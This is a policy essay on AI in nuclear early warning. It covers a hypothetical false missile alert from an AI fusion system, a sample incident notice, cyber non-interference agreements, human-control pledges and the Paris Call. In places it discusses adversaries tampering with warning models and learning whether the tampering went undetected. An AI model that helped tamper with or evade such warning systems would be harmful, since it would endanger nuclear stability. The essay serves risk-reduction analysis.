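A notice that takes ten minutes would arrive too late to prevent a rival from reacting to the first signs of an alert. In 1961 the lines came back after about four minutes, but the bombers took another eight to get into position, so a notice would still have explained what Soviet observers might see. The 1980 alert lasted about half an hour, so a notice would have arrived with most of it still to come.

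Suppose that during a tense week in the Pacific, before any fighting, an American AI fusion system shows missiles that neither the satellites nor the radars have detected. Bomber crews go to their aircraft, and staff disconnect the model. Washington then sends Beijing the following notice:

> At 14:06 a computer error produced a false missile warning. We have found no sign of an attack so far. At 14:08 some bomber crews went to their aircraft as a precaution. No bomber has taken off. Our other warning sensors are working. We will send another message by 14:40.

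| Part of the notice | How it could help China | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| A computer error caused a false warning | It explains the alert | The software can fail in this way |
| No sign of an attack so far | Washington is not blaming Beijing | A hidden intruder learns that it has escaped detection |
| Crews went to their aircraft at 14:08 | It matches what China may observe | American crews can respond within two minutes |
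| No bomber has taken off | China may be able to check this | Very little |
| Other sensors are working | It discourages an attack during the outage | Which part of the system has failed |
| Another message by 14:40 | It gives China a reason to wait | Very little, but a missed deadline could cause alarm |

The notice does not name the model, the sensors that feed it or its conventional users. Even so, a rival that collected such notices for years could learn how often American warning fails and how long repairs take. If China had tampered with the model, it would also learn from the first line that the tampering had worked. Limiting notices to failures that changed the readiness of nuclear forces would reduce both problems.

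The notice might also reveal an alert that Beijing had missed, and Beijing might respond by dispersing its own missiles. This is a reason to keep the trigger for notices narrow, but staying silent would also be risky, because Washington could not know what Chinese satellites or intelligence officers had seen.

### Why a rival might believe it

A government about to attack would also want its rival to blame the preparations on a computer error. Suppose China sees the American crews moving and puts the chance of an attack at 20%. If Washington would send the same reassuring notice 90% of the time whether or not it planned to attack, China learns nothing from the notice and should keep its estimate at 20%.

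Facts that China can check make the notice more useful. Suppose that after a real computer error, the United States would send the notice and keep its bombers on the ground 90% of the time, while a government planning an attack would do both only 45% of the time. If China receives the notice and sees the bombers still on the ground, its estimate of the chance of an attack should fall to 11%. It should not fall much further, because the United States could begin an attack with submarines and land-based missiles while its bombers waited. Visible restraint by all the forces involved in the alert would be more convincing than a promise about one of them.

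A record of honest notices is only limited evidence that the next one is honest. Reputation normally discourages lying, but a government about to start a nuclear war would have little reason to protect it. The record is still useful because it shows a rival how often innocent failures happen. If earlier false alarms led to similar alerts and nothing worse, another false alarm is a more plausible explanation for a new alert.

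Once fighting began, commanders would find many notices unacceptable. If China were firing missiles at American bases, the United States would be very unlikely to announce that the software guiding its interceptors had failed. It could still say that an alert was precautionary without giving the reason, but China would find that even harder to believe.

China could instead tell Washington that it had attacked the software only to weaken regional defences, but a state preparing a nuclear strike would also want its victim to believe that. The two governments would do better to discuss the conventional reasons for such attacks in peacetime, when neither has to decide within minutes whether the other is lying.

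### Agreements not to interfere

Limits on interference are meant to prevent attacks, whereas notices deal with the consequences of a failure or an attack. The best existing model for such limits is the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), which the American and Soviet military chiefs signed in June 1989. It commits each side to prevent its forces from interfering with the other's command networks in ways that could harm people or damage equipment. Personnel who detect such interference "may inform" the other side's personnel, who must act quickly to end it if they find that they are causing it. An annex provides radio frequencies and standard phrases for these calls.

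The agreement suits cases where two ships or aircraft jam each other by accident. It applies only in peacetime, between forces that are close to each other. Its definition of equipment covers ships, aircraft and ground hardware but not spacecraft, so it does not protect warning satellites. It probably would not cover an intruder who altered a warning model from another continent either.

Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* proposes the clause on command networks as a starting point for talks about cyber incidents. HCSS (2021), a Dutch research institute, is more sceptical. It examined the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and concluded that a similar approach would not adequately address the main problems in cyberspace. A captain can see which ship is too close and radio it, but someone who finds malware may not know whom to call, and the state responsible usually wants the operation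 to remain secret.

Acton suggests that nuclear-armed states could agree not to conduct any cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces or command systems. Inspectors could not verify compliance, but any state that cheated would risk discovery and retaliation in kind. Acton cites the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain as evidence that cyber agreements can change behaviour. American counterintelligence officials reported in 2018 that Chinese cyber activity was below its earlier level and aimed mostly at defence, computing and communications firms.

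That is modest evidence for a ban on interference with nuclear command. A company that loses trade secrets can eventually recognise a competing product, but a state might never discover that a rival had stolen knowledge of its warning model. Intelligence agencies would also resist a ban that included espionage, since they want to know whether a rival is preparing to launch.

Acton expects it to be very hard to decide which systems a ban on attacks should cover, largely because so many are dual-use. A ban limited to purely nuclear systems would leave out the American warning satellites and any AI shared with regional defence. A ban that covered every dual-use system would protect equipment that shoots down an enemy's conventional missiles, and the enemy would probably reject that in wartime. It would also encourage governments to give valuable conventional systems a minor nuclear role so that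 the ban would cover them.

Governments could instead exchange lists of protected systems. India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear installations each January under an agreement not to attack them. But a warning model, unlike a reactor, can be moved to another data centre between exchanges. A list of the computers that support nuclear warning would also help a rival choose targets if the agreement broke down.

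A narrower ban might cover only tampering with the strategic warning function, wherever it runs. States could still attack a regional tool, provided the effects did not reach nuclear warning. If the tool and the warning function shared a model, an attacker could not reliably keep to that limit, so the owner would have a reason to separate them and tell its rival it had done so.

Acton more modestly proposes that states assure each other that only a head of state or government can approve cyber operations against nuclear command, including dual-use networks. Acton also proposes that, within the American government, specialists in foreign decision-making help assess the risks and planners give the president at least two options, one of which does not interfere with nuclear forces or their command systems.

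This could prevent a military unit from taking a large risk for a small advantage. But in the hypothetical Pacific war, the Chinese planners did not know that the fusion system supported nuclear warning, so they would have had no nuclear-related reason to ask their leader to approve the operation. A better rule would require approval for attacks on certain kinds of system, such as missile-warning software and the data centres that run it, even if planners knew of no nuclear role. The leader would then have to review more proposals, and wartime commanders would press for exceptions.

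Efforts to limit anti-satellite weapons have made more progress, but mainly because of concern about debris. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, producing more than 1,500 trackable pieces. In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on others to make the same promise, while Russia and China voted against it.

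A halt to these tests might make commanders less confident in the missiles, but it would not remove them or prohibit their use in war. It also would not cover jamming, lasers, malware or satellites that can approach and disable other satellites. Dual use would again complicate a broader ban. The United States destroyed a failing satellite in 2008 with a missile-defence interceptor, and a spacecraft that can grasp a satellite to repair it could probably damage one.

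### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists similar commitments by the other three nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty, and by India and Pakistan. It also reports that the major nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

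Small differences in wording affect whether these commitments cover warning systems. The American–Chinese statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France promise human control and involvement in actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, and the Trump administration used similar language in May 2026. "Informing" should cover the assessment of a missile warning, although none of the three governments has said how much of that assessment AI may do. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role, but in 2024 it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

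The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than most national statements. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear powers to publish policies for ensuring it. It recognises that malfunctions, intrusions and misleading AI output could lead to accidental nuclear use. It also calls for confidence-building measures, which could include incident notices, but does not require any.

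The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Every nuclear weapons state opposed it or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The American delegation had objected that a related resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The votes leave the national promises in place, but they suggest that these governments want to decide for themselves what human control means.

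On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, specifically mentioning AI in early warning. According to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

Even when humans control the decision to launch, they can act on a false warning. If a faulty model shows missiles that do not exist, a president can deliberate, consult advisers and still order a launch in response. Adding another person to the decision does not help if that person sees the same false evidence.

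The promises also barely cover responses short of launch. If an officer puts bombers on alert because of a false warning, a human is in control, but a rival may still mistake the alert for preparation to attack. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* therefore calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

The gap matters more as AI spreads through nuclear headquarters. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), by the association's director, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. The statement referred to analysing large streams of data and did not mention missile warning specifically. But such analysis could inform a nuclear decision even if no machine could launch a weapon.

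To address this problem, each state could promise to keep at least two sources of warning that do not pass through the same model before a person compares them. Rivals could not inspect the software to check compliance, so the promise might mainly help officials within each state resist a cheaper design that merged all the sources.

### The Paris Call

The newest promise of incident alerts is in a civilian AI policy document, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signing France hosted on 9 November 2026. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies among the first signatories and says others may join. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, and nine companies.

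Signatories of the Paris Call commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". Early warning here means alerts about dangerous AI incidents, and the declaration does not mention missile warning or nuclear command. The detailed provisions are weaker than the overall commitment. Signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline for alerts and does not define which incidents require one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that a French safety group thinks the declaration is too weak.

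Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, and Russia is not on the published lists. The only nuclear-armed signatories are France and Britain, which are allies. The Paris Call gives Washington no way to tell Beijing or Moscow about a false warning.

It could be more useful earlier in the chain, because its signatories include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A general-purpose model's developer may be the first to discover that an update has made the model unreliable or that someone has tampered with it. If armed forces had built that model into their tools, a quick alert would let them switch to a backup before a crisis. The developer would need to know that the armed forces were using the affected version, and officials would need to know whether any nuclear warning staff relied on it.
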